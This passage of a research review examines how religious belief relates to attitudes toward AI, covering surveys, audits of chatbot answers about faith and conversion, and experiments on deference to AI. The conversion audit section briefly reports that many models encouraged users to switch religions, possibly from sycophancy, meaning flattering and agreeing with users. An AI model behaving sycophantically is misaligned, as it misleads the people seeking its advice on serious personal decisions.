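Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans who attended Protestant services at least monthly. Sixty-one percent agreed that they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. This figure is not comparable with Pew's 52%, because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement about AI in daily life.

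The share was 67% among people with evangelical beliefs and 55% among other churchgoers. Lifeway Research counted people as having evangelical beliefs only if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is their highest authority and that it is very important to them to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus. Such people have an unusually large stake in Christianity's future and might worry about anything that could affect it, so the gap may reflect commitment to the faith more than suspicion of AI. Even in this group, 40% saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI to help prepare sermons.

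### Age, education, politics and experience with AI

Religious and nonreligious people also differ in ways that have little to do with faith. Such a difference is a confounder if it influences both religiosity and attitudes to AI, because it can make the two look related when neither affects the other.

Age may explain some of the modest link that Palm and colleagues found between religiosity and concern about AI. Their model does not adjust for age, and older Americans are more religious on average. Older Americans were also more concerned about AI in 2024, the year of the survey. McClain and Park report that 39% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited that year, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. Omitting age would matter less now, because concern among people under 30 had risen to 55% by June 2026, while the figure for the oldest group was still 59%.

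In Barna's data, by contrast, young adults were much more worried than older ones. Thirty-eight percent of Gen Z, the youngest adults, scored high on risk, compared with 6% of baby boomers. The way Barna calculated the score may explain part of the conflict with Pew. Most adults called AI a threat but far fewer scored high on risk, so a high score evidently required more than agreeing with that statement.

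Barna suggests that age and exposure to AI may matter as much as faith in explaining who has both great hope and great worry about AI. But age probably does not explain why practicing Christians hold this mixed view more often than people with no faith. Young people were especially likely to hold it in Barna's data, and Americans without a religion tend to be young, so comparing people of the same age would probably widen the gap.

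In Lifeway Research's survey, 67% of churchgoers with some college education but no degree were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 56% of those with a bachelor's degree. This 11-point gap is almost as large as the gap between churchgoers with and without evangelical beliefs. Lifeway compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so differences in education could account for some of the gap between those two groups.

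Politics is harder to account for. Palm and colleagues found that neither Republicans nor Democrats stood out in their level of concern, which suggests that party loyalty does not explain the religious difference, but moral outlook still might. If a religious upbringing makes people less morally progressive and therefore warier of AI, then moral progressivism is a mediator, as *God or the Machine?* proposes. But people may also leave a church because its moral views no longer match their own. Moral progressivism would then be a confounder, and the correlations could look the same even if religion itself had no effect on attitudes to AI.

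Experience with AI may matter more than any of these. In Palm and colleagues' survey, people who used tools such as ChatGPT more were less concerned about AI and much more supportive of its development. If religious people used AI less, that alone would make them warier, but it is not safe to assume that they do. Zheng and colleagues take the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that openness to AI and resistance to it may coexist among believers.

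### Beyond Christianity and the West

Most of these surveys cover Christians in Europe and the Americas. The multinational Pew survey that Jackson and colleagues reanalyzed is an important exception, with 2,675 Hindus in India, 1,144 Muslims in Malaysia and more than 500 Buddhists each in Japan and Taiwan. The average relationship across all these people was slightly negative, but it could still be strong in one faith and absent in another.

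Some evidence suggests that attitudes to AI differ between faiths. Mantello and colleagues surveyed 1,015 young people from 48 countries about employers' use of AI that detects and responds to emotions. Respondents who were more religious were more anxious about it, especially among Muslims and Buddhists. Kozak and Fel cite research in which the more religious followers of historically dominant Christian churches were less anxious about AI. The Chilean survey found the opposite in a country with a long Catholic history.

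Researchers' explanations for wariness of AI among Christians may not apply to followers of other religions. The doctrine that God made humans in his image cannot explain why a devout Buddhist would fear AI, since Buddhism does not teach it. An aversion to interfering with nature could explain wariness across more religions.

### Whether AI makes people less religious

Working with AI may make people less religious, which would complicate all of these results. If it also makes people fonder of AI, the most religious people would tend to be those who had worked with AI least. Surveys would then find that believers are warier of AI even if their faith had no effect on their views of it.

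Jackson and colleagues present five studies to support the idea that automation (robots and AI) reduces religiosity. They argue that people have long turned to gods for help with problems beyond human ability, such as illness and bad harvests. If machines seem able to solve these problems, people may feel less need to pray.

Their first study covered 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. It combined counts of industrial robots with surveys in which about two million people said whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for national wealth, access to electricity and the spread of mobile phones. They found that religiosity also fell by about 3% per decade in US metropolitan areas where the number of robots grew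 quickly.

Neither study measured anyone's contact with AI. Most people never see an industrial robot at work. The international result was much the same when the researchers counted only agricultural robots or only construction robots. They treat this as a sign that the finding is robust, but it could equally mean that the number of robots reflects some other feature of these countries that drives religious decline.

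The third study followed individuals over time, using 11 years of data from a New Zealand survey with 69,021 participants. It estimated their exposure to AI from how important programming was in their jobs. People whose jobs scored one standard deviation above average had 45% lower odds of believing in God. Nonreligious people may be more likely to become programmers, though, so changes in the same person over time are more informative. Within individuals, the relationship was much weaker, with an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 would mean no relationship. The importance of programming is also a poor measure of contact with AI, especially in the early years of the survey, which began in 2009.

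The fourth study took place at a food manufacturer in Indonesia that was introducing AI, and 191 of the 238 participants were Muslim. Employees who used AI more in one week gave religion less importance and practiced it less often in the next. This remained true after Jackson and colleagues adjusted for how religious the employees had been at the start. However, they measured religiosity with different questions in the two weeks, so they could not directly observe whether anyone became less religious.

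The last study was an experiment with 1,371 people. Half read about advances in AI and half about scientific findings, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. They rated how far the reading had strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group's ratings were 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale. Participants were assigned at random, so the reading probably caused this difference. But the result does not show that AI reduced anyone's faith, because no group read about a neutral subject. The science articles may have strengthened people's faith while the AI articles left it unchanged.

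Jackson and colleagues make a plausible case that automation slightly weakens religion, and they acknowledge that causation may also run the other way if religious people dislike automation because they find it threatening. A small effect of automation on religion could explain the survey results, because most of the attitude differences are also small. Researchers could test both possibilities by asking the same people about their faith and their views of AI every year. If religion makes people wary of AI, devout people should become more negative about it than similar but less devout people as it spreads. If AI weakens religion, people who start using it heavily should lose faith faster than similar people who do not.

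## Surveys and audits of moral and spiritual advice from AI

People who are wary of AI in general may still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother or leave a marriage. Researchers have surveyed how often religious people ask such questions and how much they would trust the answers, and others have audited the answers. Most of this evidence bears on deference to AI, and little of it concerns laws or regulators.

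### Who asks chatbots for moral advice

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September, balancing each sample by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Nearly six in ten participants were Christian, and about a quarter were atheists or agnostics, so the researchers could compare believers with nonbelievers. Participants reported how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot, on scales from 1 ("never") to 7 ("once a day or more").

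Seeking advice from chatbots was more closely correlated with religious practice (0.31 in March and 0.33 in September) than with how religious people considered themselves (0.21 and 0.27). Practice may matter more than identity, but the questions about practice and chatbots used the same frequency scale, so people who overstate how often they do things would strengthen the correlation between them.

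Age, education, income, social status and politics explain little of the link between religious practice and advice seeking. Before the researchers adjusted for these factors, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.32 points more advice seeking in March and 0.36 in September, compared with 0.30 in both studies after the adjustment. Differences they did not adjust for, such as loneliness, could still contribute to the link.

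### Asking everyone or revering machines

Religious people might consult chatbots because they seek moral advice from many sources, or because they see AI as a moral authority. Zheng and colleagues examined both explanations by asking participants how often they sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none explicitly religious, and whether they considered chatbots "trusted authorities" on moral questions.

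They then treated each answer as a possible mediator. In March, each extra point of religious practice was associated with 0.26 points more general advice seeking. Among equally religious people, each extra point of general advice seeking was associated with one point more advice seeking from chatbots. Multiplying the two gives 0.26, which is 81% of the total association of 0.32 between religious practice and seeking advice from chatbots. The same calculation for perceived authority gives 0.12, or 38%.

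These percentages add up to more than 100 because the mediators overlap. People who seek advice widely also tend to see chatbots as authorities, so testing each mediator separately counts their shared effect more than once. The researchers therefore also estimated the mediators together, along with others such as open-mindedness on moral issues.

| Share of the link with religious practice | March, alone | September, alone | March, together | September, together |
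|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice seeking | 81% | 66% | 72% | 45% |
| Perceived authority of AI | 38% | 32% | 21% | 23% |

General advice seeking was the larger mediator in every comparison. The role of perceived authority is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the mediation estimates do not adjust for age, politics and the other controls. With those controls, religious practice no longer predicted perceived authority in the September study. The estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.18. A relationship is still possible, since the top of that range is close to the 0.20 that the researchers found in March. They also changed the question slightly between the two studies, from "accurate moral advice" to "moral advice".

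Another result counts against the idea that believers obey chatbots out of a habit of obedience. In the September study, religious people had much more respect for authority in general. Tested alone, this respect seemed to explain about a third of the link. When the researchers included the other mediators, it explained nothing, and the tendency to see chatbots as humanlike also lost almost all its apparent influence.

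These results therefore fit a general habit of seeking advice better than a reverence for machines. However, participants rated chatbots and the other sources on the same scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers would make general advice seeking look more important than it is. The perceived authority of chatbots also matters for people of any faith or none. In September, it predicted how often people consulted chatbots about as strongly as general advice seeking did, although frequent use may also lead people to see chatbots as authorities.

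People can seek advice from an AI without deferring to it. A woman who asks a chatbot, her sister and a colleague about the same dilemma still has to weigh their answers herself. Asking several sources could keep her from relying too much on any one of them, but it could also let her keep asking until someone agrees with her. Zheng and colleagues warn that AI can influence even people who never decide to follow it, citing an experiment in which biased suggestions from an AI writing assistant shifted users' views on social issues.

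### How far Christians would trust AI's advice

Barna asked directly about trust in AI, and agreement fell as the questions came closer to deference. 48% of practicing Christians would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, but only 34% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60% disagreed. Only 26% trusted AI to decide which interpretation of scripture is best or correct, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*. This question comes closest to deference because the AI would settle a matter that believers could study for themselves.

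Practicing Christians in Barna's survey trusted AI less with spiritual growth than with any of the six other areas of life covered. Sixty-one percent would trust AI's advice on financial stability, and 53% on building relationships.

Foust (2026), in *4 in 10 Christians Say AI Has Helped Them with Bible Study*, reports that about 40% of practicing Christians said AI had helped them with Bible study, prayer or spiritual growth. Yet 83% of practicing Christians worry about AI misinterpreting scripture. These views can coexist because someone may trust a chatbot to suggest a prayer routine but not to explain a disputed doctrine. They may also trust themselves to notice its mistakes but worry that other people won't.

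Sixty percent of the pastors surveyed wanted AI to explain all the major interpretations of a difficult passage without choosing between them. Ten percent wanted it to identify the correct one, and 5% rejected its use for this purpose. A chatbot that followed the majority's preference would leave the decision to the reader, but it would still select which interpretations to treat as major.

Churches could help members check what AI tells them, but few seem ready to. Foust reports that 31% of practicing Christians wanted guidance on AI from their pastors, while only 12% of pastors felt comfortable teaching about it. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* cites a separate survey of church leaders, in which 64% considered it extremely or somewhat important for churches to have a policy on AI, but only 5% said their church had one. Companies may provide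 guidance instead. An executive at Gloo, the church technology company that worked with Barna, advised pastors to choose tools "aligned to God's word".

### Why Pew found more opposition

Pew's results seem to contradict Barna's. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Seventy-three percent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, while 8% said it should play a small role and 3% a big one. More people rejected AI for this than for matchmaking (66%) or for decisions about how to govern the country (60%).

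In Barna's survey, 30% of all US adults agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 11% in Pew's survey wanted AI to play any role in advising people about their faith. Barna's figure covers all adults, so the fact that practicing Christians are only part of the population cannot fully explain the difference.

The wording of the questions may account for much of the difference. Pew asked what AI *should* do, which invites people to think about everyone who might use it, including children and people in distress. Barna asked about personal trust, and people can trust something for themselves that they would not recommend to others. "Growing spiritually" is also broader than "faith in God" and might include meditation. The comparison with pastors is also hard to interpret, because an atheist who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could reasonably call them equally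 trustworthy.

The surveys also recruited people differently. Pew randomly samples home addresses, whereas Barna filled demographic quotas online, a method that may attract people who are more comfortable with technology. Researchers could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the samples by randomly giving each person in a single sample one of the two questions.

Neither survey measured support for institutional oversight, although Pew's question comes closer because it concerns the role AI should play in society.

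### Answers that leave religion out

Chatbots seldom mention religion when people ask for advice on everyday moral problems. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI models on 150 questions about subjects such as grief, forgiveness and honesty. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and faith communities contributed others. None mentioned religion. Each model answered each question once, with no information about the user. Another AI model then checked the answers for any reference to a religion, religious practice or religious leader, counting even a suggestion to pray or meditate. Only about 8% of answers contained such a reference.

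The researchers also asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion. Axios reports that people expected religion in answers about grief and loss 59% of the time, while the models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethics.

These gaps probably exaggerate how far chatbots fall short of what people want. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers, so they were bound to find a large gap. People's ratings also averaged about 3 on a five-point scale, meaning religion would "maybe" come up. The survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and given Pew's results, many Americans might expect a friend to mention prayer but prefer a chatbot not to.

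Some of the scoring is also questionable. The paper cites one answer as an example of a response with no religious content, although the answer recommends talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". Another example gives the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years without discussing creation stories, but many believers would consider that a perfectly good answer.

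The paper also concludes that models mention religion more readily when asked abstract questions than when asked about practical situations such as grief. Its results by theme do not clearly support this, because the models mentioned religion more often in answers about grief than in those about meaning and purpose.

The low overall rate still matters for personal oversight. Wingate told Axios that the models encouraged people to talk to parents, friends, teachers and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. A believer who follows this advice may never speak to the person best placed to correct a chatbot's religious mistakes. Wingate and colleagues do not interpret the omissions as hostility to religion. They suggest that a chatbot could ask whether the user wants a religious perspective, which would avoid both ignoring faith and imposing it.

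Chatbots can also make serious mistakes when the subject is explicitly religious. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes a test of Islamic law that covered seven schools of jurisprudence and 1,200 years of texts. The best model answered 68% of the questions correctly and invented material in 21% of cases. Most believers ask easier questions, but they may be less able than the scholars who wrote the test to spot an invented ruling.

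### Answers about changing religion

Another audit, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), examined whether chatbots treat religions evenly when someone is thinking of converting. The researchers tested 20 models on 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism. They posed as a lifelong member of one group who now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. Each model answered for all 182 possible conversions, counting each direction separately, for a total of 3,640 answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement).

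For each religion, the researchers compared the average score for joining it with the average score for leaving it. Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism did best on this measure, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism did worst. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower.

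Every answer about moving from one religion to another counts toward both leaving the first and joining the second, so the joining and leaving scores balance across all 14 groups. If models favor one religion even slightly, at least one other must appear disfavored. The evidence that the preferences are real therefore comes from their size and consistency. Israelsen and colleagues found similar patterns when they reworded the question and when they changed which pairs of religions they included.

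The AI judge seems to have been fairly reliable. Six people from the research group scored 28 of the answers, and the judge came within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. But the instructions described the task as detecting bias, which may have affected the judge's scores, and the human raters also had bias in mind.

The overall ranking hides large differences between models. Buddhism came out about even on average because some models strongly favored it and others strongly disfavored it. Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it. The researchers suggest that this encouragement may reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

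Axios calls these preferences bias, but Israelsen and colleagues decline to. Religions differ in how much they demand of members and how readily they accept newcomers, so good advice need not treat them all the same. One model warned a Jewish user who felt drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses about the group's failed prophecies and the psychological harm of leaving it. Such a warning could be accurate and useful even though it would lower the group's score.

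The audit did not test whether the answers affected anyone's decision. It also used a single message with no earlier conversation, whereas someone considering conversion might talk to a chatbot for weeks. Both this audit and the one on omissions tested models available in May 2026, and newer models may answer differently.

### The limits users set

Interviews can reveal which kinds of help from AI believers accept and which they object to, but the samples are too small to show how common these views are. For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, eight young Korean Christians kept diaries of their prayers for two weeks. One had tried using ChatGPT to write prayers but found the results unsatisfying because they left him nothing to work out for himself. He preferred a Bible app that asked what he thought about a verse.

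The researchers then showed 21 Korean Christians storyboards for four possible AI tools. They concluded that AI should prompt reflection without doing it for the user, but participants' willingness to use the tools only partly fits this conclusion. The most popular tool, which fourteen would use, searched their messages and photos for things to be thankful for, although some participants objected that finding these things oneself is the point of a prayer of gratitude. Only nine would use a chatbot that asked probing questions about their prayers. The gratitude tool is used before prayer, whereas the chatbot is used during it. One participant feared that debating with the chatbot could place it "between the user and God".

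Some of the 15 Bangladeshi Hindus interviewed for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* valued AI because it made scripture easier to approach. One woman who had not grown up studying the texts called it "a bridge" between their teachings and problems such as stress at work. A man whose caste traditionally barred him from touching certain scriptures used AI as a "loophole" to learn what they said. He did not accept AI as a religious authority, since he was unsure whether its answers were accurate.

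Others objected when AI presented one reading as final. A participant who had tried a chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita found its answers confident but generic. He said the meaning of the verses changed for him with his circumstances, and that Krishna could guide the warrior Arjuna because he knew him deeply, as no chatbot could. He also worried that people who once consulted a scholar or several books would now settle for an instant answer. Like the pastors in Barna's survey, these participants wanted AI to leave room for interpretation.

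Asking the same chatbot a reworded question may not be much of a check on its first answer, because it may only repeat the view that the new wording implies. One participant who asked about caste got an idealized account based on personal qualities and duties, which did not match the inherited hierarchy he knew in Bangladesh. Other participants found that differently worded questions could lead AI to repeat the assumption that caste depends on birth.

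## Experiments on God, machines and deference

Zheng and colleagues found that people who are more religious ask chatbots for moral advice more often, but that correlation cannot show whether religion is the cause. Experiments can give better evidence of cause. Psychologists have reminded people of God before offering them AI recommendations, replaced preachers with robots, and told people that an AI had already predicted their next choice. These experiments concern deference to AI rather than support for laws or regulators.

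### Reminders of God

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) tested the effect of God salience, the state of having God in mind, in eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. Other reminders were subtler, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*. For example, some people in a dental clinic's waiting room heard music that evoked God, while others heard secular music.

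The experiments covered choices about entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. People with God in mind relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider recommendations from AI. They did not come to prefer AI, but Cutright, a marketing professor at Duke University, said that people's usual preference for human advice weakened until the choice was "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations".

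Karataş and Cutright explained the effect by arguing that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. On this account, human advice loses some of its advantage over a machine's, but AI does not come to seem divine. The researchers also considered whether God and AI might seem alike because both are mysterious, but their data did not support this.

Even at face value, these results are limited evidence of deference. A person who takes a film recommendation from an AI instead of a friend has changed advisers but may not rely on advice any more than before. A better test would have people judge for themselves first, then measure how often they abandoned that judgment when an AI disagreed.

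The effect would still matter if companies could exploit it. Cutright suggested that businesses could use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" to make customers more open to AI recommendations, and that more religious areas might be good places to introduce them. If this worked, a company could make people less wary of its AI without making the AI more accurate.

### The failed replication

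Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five experiments that had been run online, closely following the original procedures, and detected no effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. In the first four experiments, the correlations between God salience and reliance on AI were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00.

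A correlation of 0.03 is tiny, too small to be of much use in marketing. If half of all participants chose the AI's recommendation, that correlation would mean that about 51.5% of those who had thought about God chose it, compared with 48.5% of the rest.

Karataş and Cutright answered in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that the size of the effect depends on whether participants properly carry out the task meant to make them think about God, and on their attitude to AI beforehand. Both ideas are plausible. Someone who types a few careless words about God may not have God in mind, and someone who already likes AI recommendations has no aversion to them that thinking about God could reduce.

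However, analyzing only the people who completed the task properly can create a false effect, because random assignment makes only the full groups comparable. People willing to write seriously about God are probably more religious, on average, than people willing to write seriously about an ordinary day. Cutright also said that religious people in these studies generally had a stronger preference for AI recommendations than nonreligious people. If researchers drop the careless writers from both groups, the people left in the God group could favor AI more even if the writing had no effect on anyone.

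Prior attitudes to AI are a safer moderator if researchers measure them before the task. But researchers who search for subgroups after a failed replication can test many, and some will show an effect by chance. A new experiment with both moderators specified in advance would address this problem. Moore and colleagues could not explain why the effects had failed to appear, but noted that because they had followed the original procedures so closely, any moderators must be "well hidden".

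*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan that tested the steps of the proposed explanation. The 168 people in one study and 120 in the other wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made people feel smaller in both studies. It did not change how they saw human imperfection, rated AI-generated art or made investment decisions, so only the first step of the explanation seems to have held.

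These samples were small enough to miss a modest effect. The researchers also suggest that culture may explain the result, since many people in Japan see the divine as intimate rather than absolute. Culture is a less convincing explanation for the failed online replications, which reused the original procedures.

Similar research on reminders of God has had the same trouble. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies in which such reminders made people take more risks, all with statistically significant results. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two preregistered replications with 1,104 participants that did not reproduce the effect. The nine successes should themselves have raised suspicion, because even if the effect were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, all nine would succeed only about 13% of the time.

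The replications did not support the general claim that thinking about God makes people rely more on AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat three of the original experiments, including the one in the dental clinic, so an effect might still exist in some settings. But those three experiments need replication before anyone relies on them.

Karataş and Cutright also analyzed data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors, automated services that give financial advice. The failed replications do not affect this analysis, because it did not depend on a writing task. The analysis is only correlational, but it fits the finding that religiously practicing students in Poland and the United Kingdom were more willing to entrust tasks to AI.

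### Robots in the pulpit

A temple that lets a machine preach lends it the temple's standing, which could give the machine more authority than a passing thought of God would. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) still expected the machine to fail as a preacher. They drew on the theory that people learn beliefs from those who show they hold them, usually by doing something that would leave them worse off if the belief were false. For example, a person can show they believe a strange mushroom is safe by eating it. Clergy show their faith through practices such as celibacy, which a robot cannot do because it has no desires to give up.

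The researchers' first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where Mindar, an android modeled on the Buddhist goddess of mercy, has preached since 2019. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard a sermon from either Mindar or a human preacher, leaving out people who had come specifically to see the robot. On a five-point scale, visitors rated Mindar's credibility at 3.12 and the human preacher's at 3.51.

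Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, for taking part and could donate any of it to the temple. Sixty-eight percent of those who had heard Mindar gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human. However, the robot's audience was not detectably less likely to give the full 1,000 yen.

The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to a preacher, and the two audiences differed. In Mindar's audience, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% in the human preacher's. After the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, the odds of giving were still 44% lower among those who had heard Mindar. The sermons differed too. Mindar always delivered the same 25-minute performance with audiovisual effects, while the human sermons varied, so some visitors may have been responding to the sermon rather than the preacher.

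The gap in donations depended on what visitors thought of human clergy. Those who considered the human preacher highly credible had much lower odds of donating if they heard the robot, while there was no detectable difference among the others. Perhaps a robot disappoints mainly people who expect something from a preacher.

In the second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot preached on randomly chosen days and a human preached on the others. Both delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*, a central Taoist text. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human on a five-point scale. They also rated the temple 0.80 points less credible on the days the robot preached.

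Visitors who heard the robot donated about 27% less of the five Singapore dollars they received for taking part. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. Scientific American's *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*, an article by members of the research team, reports that 18% were willing after the robot's sermon and 30% after the human's.

The random assignment was weaker than the number of visitors suggests. The researchers assigned conditions by day over two weeks, which allowed about 14 assignments at most, but their statistics treated each visitor as separately assigned. Bad weather or an unusual group of visitors on a couple of days could have affected one condition more than the other. This probably does not explain the drop in credibility, which was large. The result for flyers is less secure, because it would have been only modestly convincing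 even with 239 separate assignments.

The third study ran online and replaced the robot with software. The researchers showed 274 American Christians a short sermon written by Jackson, telling some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Participants imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and their Christian identity. On a ten-point scale, the average was 5.41 for the sermon attributed to AI and 6.41 for the one attributed to a preacher. Since everyone read the same words, the label must have caused the difference, but people may not accurately predict their own reactions.

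Some of the credibility gap comes from how the researchers measured credibility. They asked, among other things, whether the preacher "believes the message of the sermon". Someone who thinks robots have no beliefs has to give a low rating, even if they trust the robot to recite scripture accurately. The donations are better evidence because they measure behavior.

None of the studies included people who heard no sermon. The title says that robot preachers undermine commitment, but the results would look the same if human preachers strengthened it and robots had no effect. Either way, a temple that replaces its preacher with a robot can expect less commitment than before. Religious institutions that depend on donations therefore have a reason to keep human preachers, whatever the law allows.

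These findings are compatible with the evidence that religious people consult chatbots more often. A preacher is supposed to inspire commitment, while someone who asks a chatbot about a difficult verse may only want an explanation. The same person could find a machine unconvincing as a preacher but useful for explaining a verse.

People's doubts about machine preachers may also fade. The supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* reports that in Singapore the credibility gap between the preachers was 0.84 points among visitors who attributed more mental abilities to robots and 1.48 points among those who attributed fewer. The researchers ran the online study before ChatGPT's release. Today's chatbots hold long personal conversations, and their users may attribute more of a mind to them than visitors did to a robot reciting a text. But believing robots had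 minds made no detectable difference to how visitors judged the temple for using a robot.

### An AI that seems to know what people will do

An AI could influence people without preaching or recommending anything, if they believed it could predict what they would do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 1,305 people. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick analyzed in 1969.

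A participant can take both Box A and Box B, or Box B alone. Box A contains $1. The researchers tell the participant that an AI has already predicted this choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant does not know the prediction, and their choice cannot change what is in Box B.

| AI's prediction | Payment for Box B alone | Payment for both boxes |
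|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. But people who believe the AI can foresee their choice may reason that those who take both boxes usually find Box B empty, while those who take only Box B usually find $3 in it. They may therefore give up the guaranteed $1.

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took Box B alone when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what was in the box. The second study, with 601 people, found a larger gap. When the researchers simply mentioned an AI's prediction, 45% gave up the dollar, compared with about 15% when a random device filled the box.

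Other participants in the second study first answered eight questions from a chatbot. It was instructed to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted", and to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The conversation had no detectable effect, and 42% of these participants gave up the dollar. Merely mentioning an AI was evidently enough, even though no AI in any of the studies made predictions.

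Naito and Shirado estimate that giving up the dollar reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Across the two studies, about 43% of participants in the AI groups gave it up, an average loss of 43 cents a person. That is 10.7% of the $4 they could have had if the AI always predicted they would take Box B alone, and 42.9% of the $1 available if it always predicted they would take both boxes.

This overstates the cost of the AI's involvement, because some people leave the dollar behind without any AI. In the random groups, about 18% did so, an average loss of 18 cents a person. Mentioning an AI therefore increased the average loss by about 25 cents.

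### When giving up the dollar makes sense

Nozick's problem is famous because philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. People who reason causally consider only what their choice can bring about. Their choice cannot change the contents of Box B, so they conclude that they should take both boxes. People who reason evidentially treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted, so whether they should take both boxes depends on how accurate they think the AI is.

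Let p be the probability that the AI correctly predicts a person's choice, and assume it is the same for either choice. Someone who takes Box B alone gets $3 when the AI is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an average of 3p dollars. Someone who takes both boxes gets the guaranteed $1, plus $3 when the AI is wrong, for an average of 1 + 3(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, dollars. Taking Box B alone pays more on average only if 3p > 4 − 3p, which means p > 2/3.

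Naito and Shirado give a general formula in their supplement that produces the same threshold, but they do not compare that threshold with participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy. In the second study that estimate was about 62%, although nobody had told participants how accurate the AI was. At 62% accuracy, taking Box B alone pays $1.86 on average and taking both boxes pays $2.14, so even evidential reasoning favored taking both.

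An average can hide very different individual beliefs, but Naito and Shirado found no statistically significant difference in estimates of the AI's accuracy between participants who took only Box B and those who took both boxes. If these beliefs drove the choices, the first group should have given clearly higher estimates, because a participant who thought the AI was right 90% of the time had a good evidential reason to leave the dollar behind, while one who put its accuracy at 40% did not.

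Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed instead in how they connected their choice to the prediction. Someone may believe that the AI has probably predicted their choice correctly, but still treat the decision as free and so take both boxes. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which people mix the two kinds of reasoning, and estimated the weight on evidential reasoning at 0.68 when an AI made the prediction and 0.44 when a random device filled the box. These estimates were imprecise. The model gave an 83% probability that the weight was really higher with the AI, which the researchers acknowledge is not decisive.

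Confusion probably explains some of the choices. All participants had passed a comprehension check, but one who took only Box B wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict," even though Box B is empty if the AI fails to predict that choice. Several others also described trying to outguess the AI, which is hard to call faith in it. The people who left the dollar behind when a wheel filled the box had no evidential reason to do so either. Whatever led them to leave it cannot explain the whole result, though, since participants in the AI groups gave up the dollar much more often.

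In exploratory analyses, people who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy and people who were more willing to take risks were more likely to give up the dollar. Attitudes to AI and beliefs about free will made no detectable difference. If the result for AI literacy holds up, teaching people how to use AI may not stop them from overestimating what it can infer about them.

### Human experts and repeated failures

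The third study, with 303 participants, compared AI with human experts in three imagined situations. In one, a job applicant has interviewed with a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already made its prediction and its final decision. The applicant must now decide whether to accept an interview with an equally attractive company. Turning down the interview cannot change the first company's decision, but it feels like what someone who gets the offer would do.

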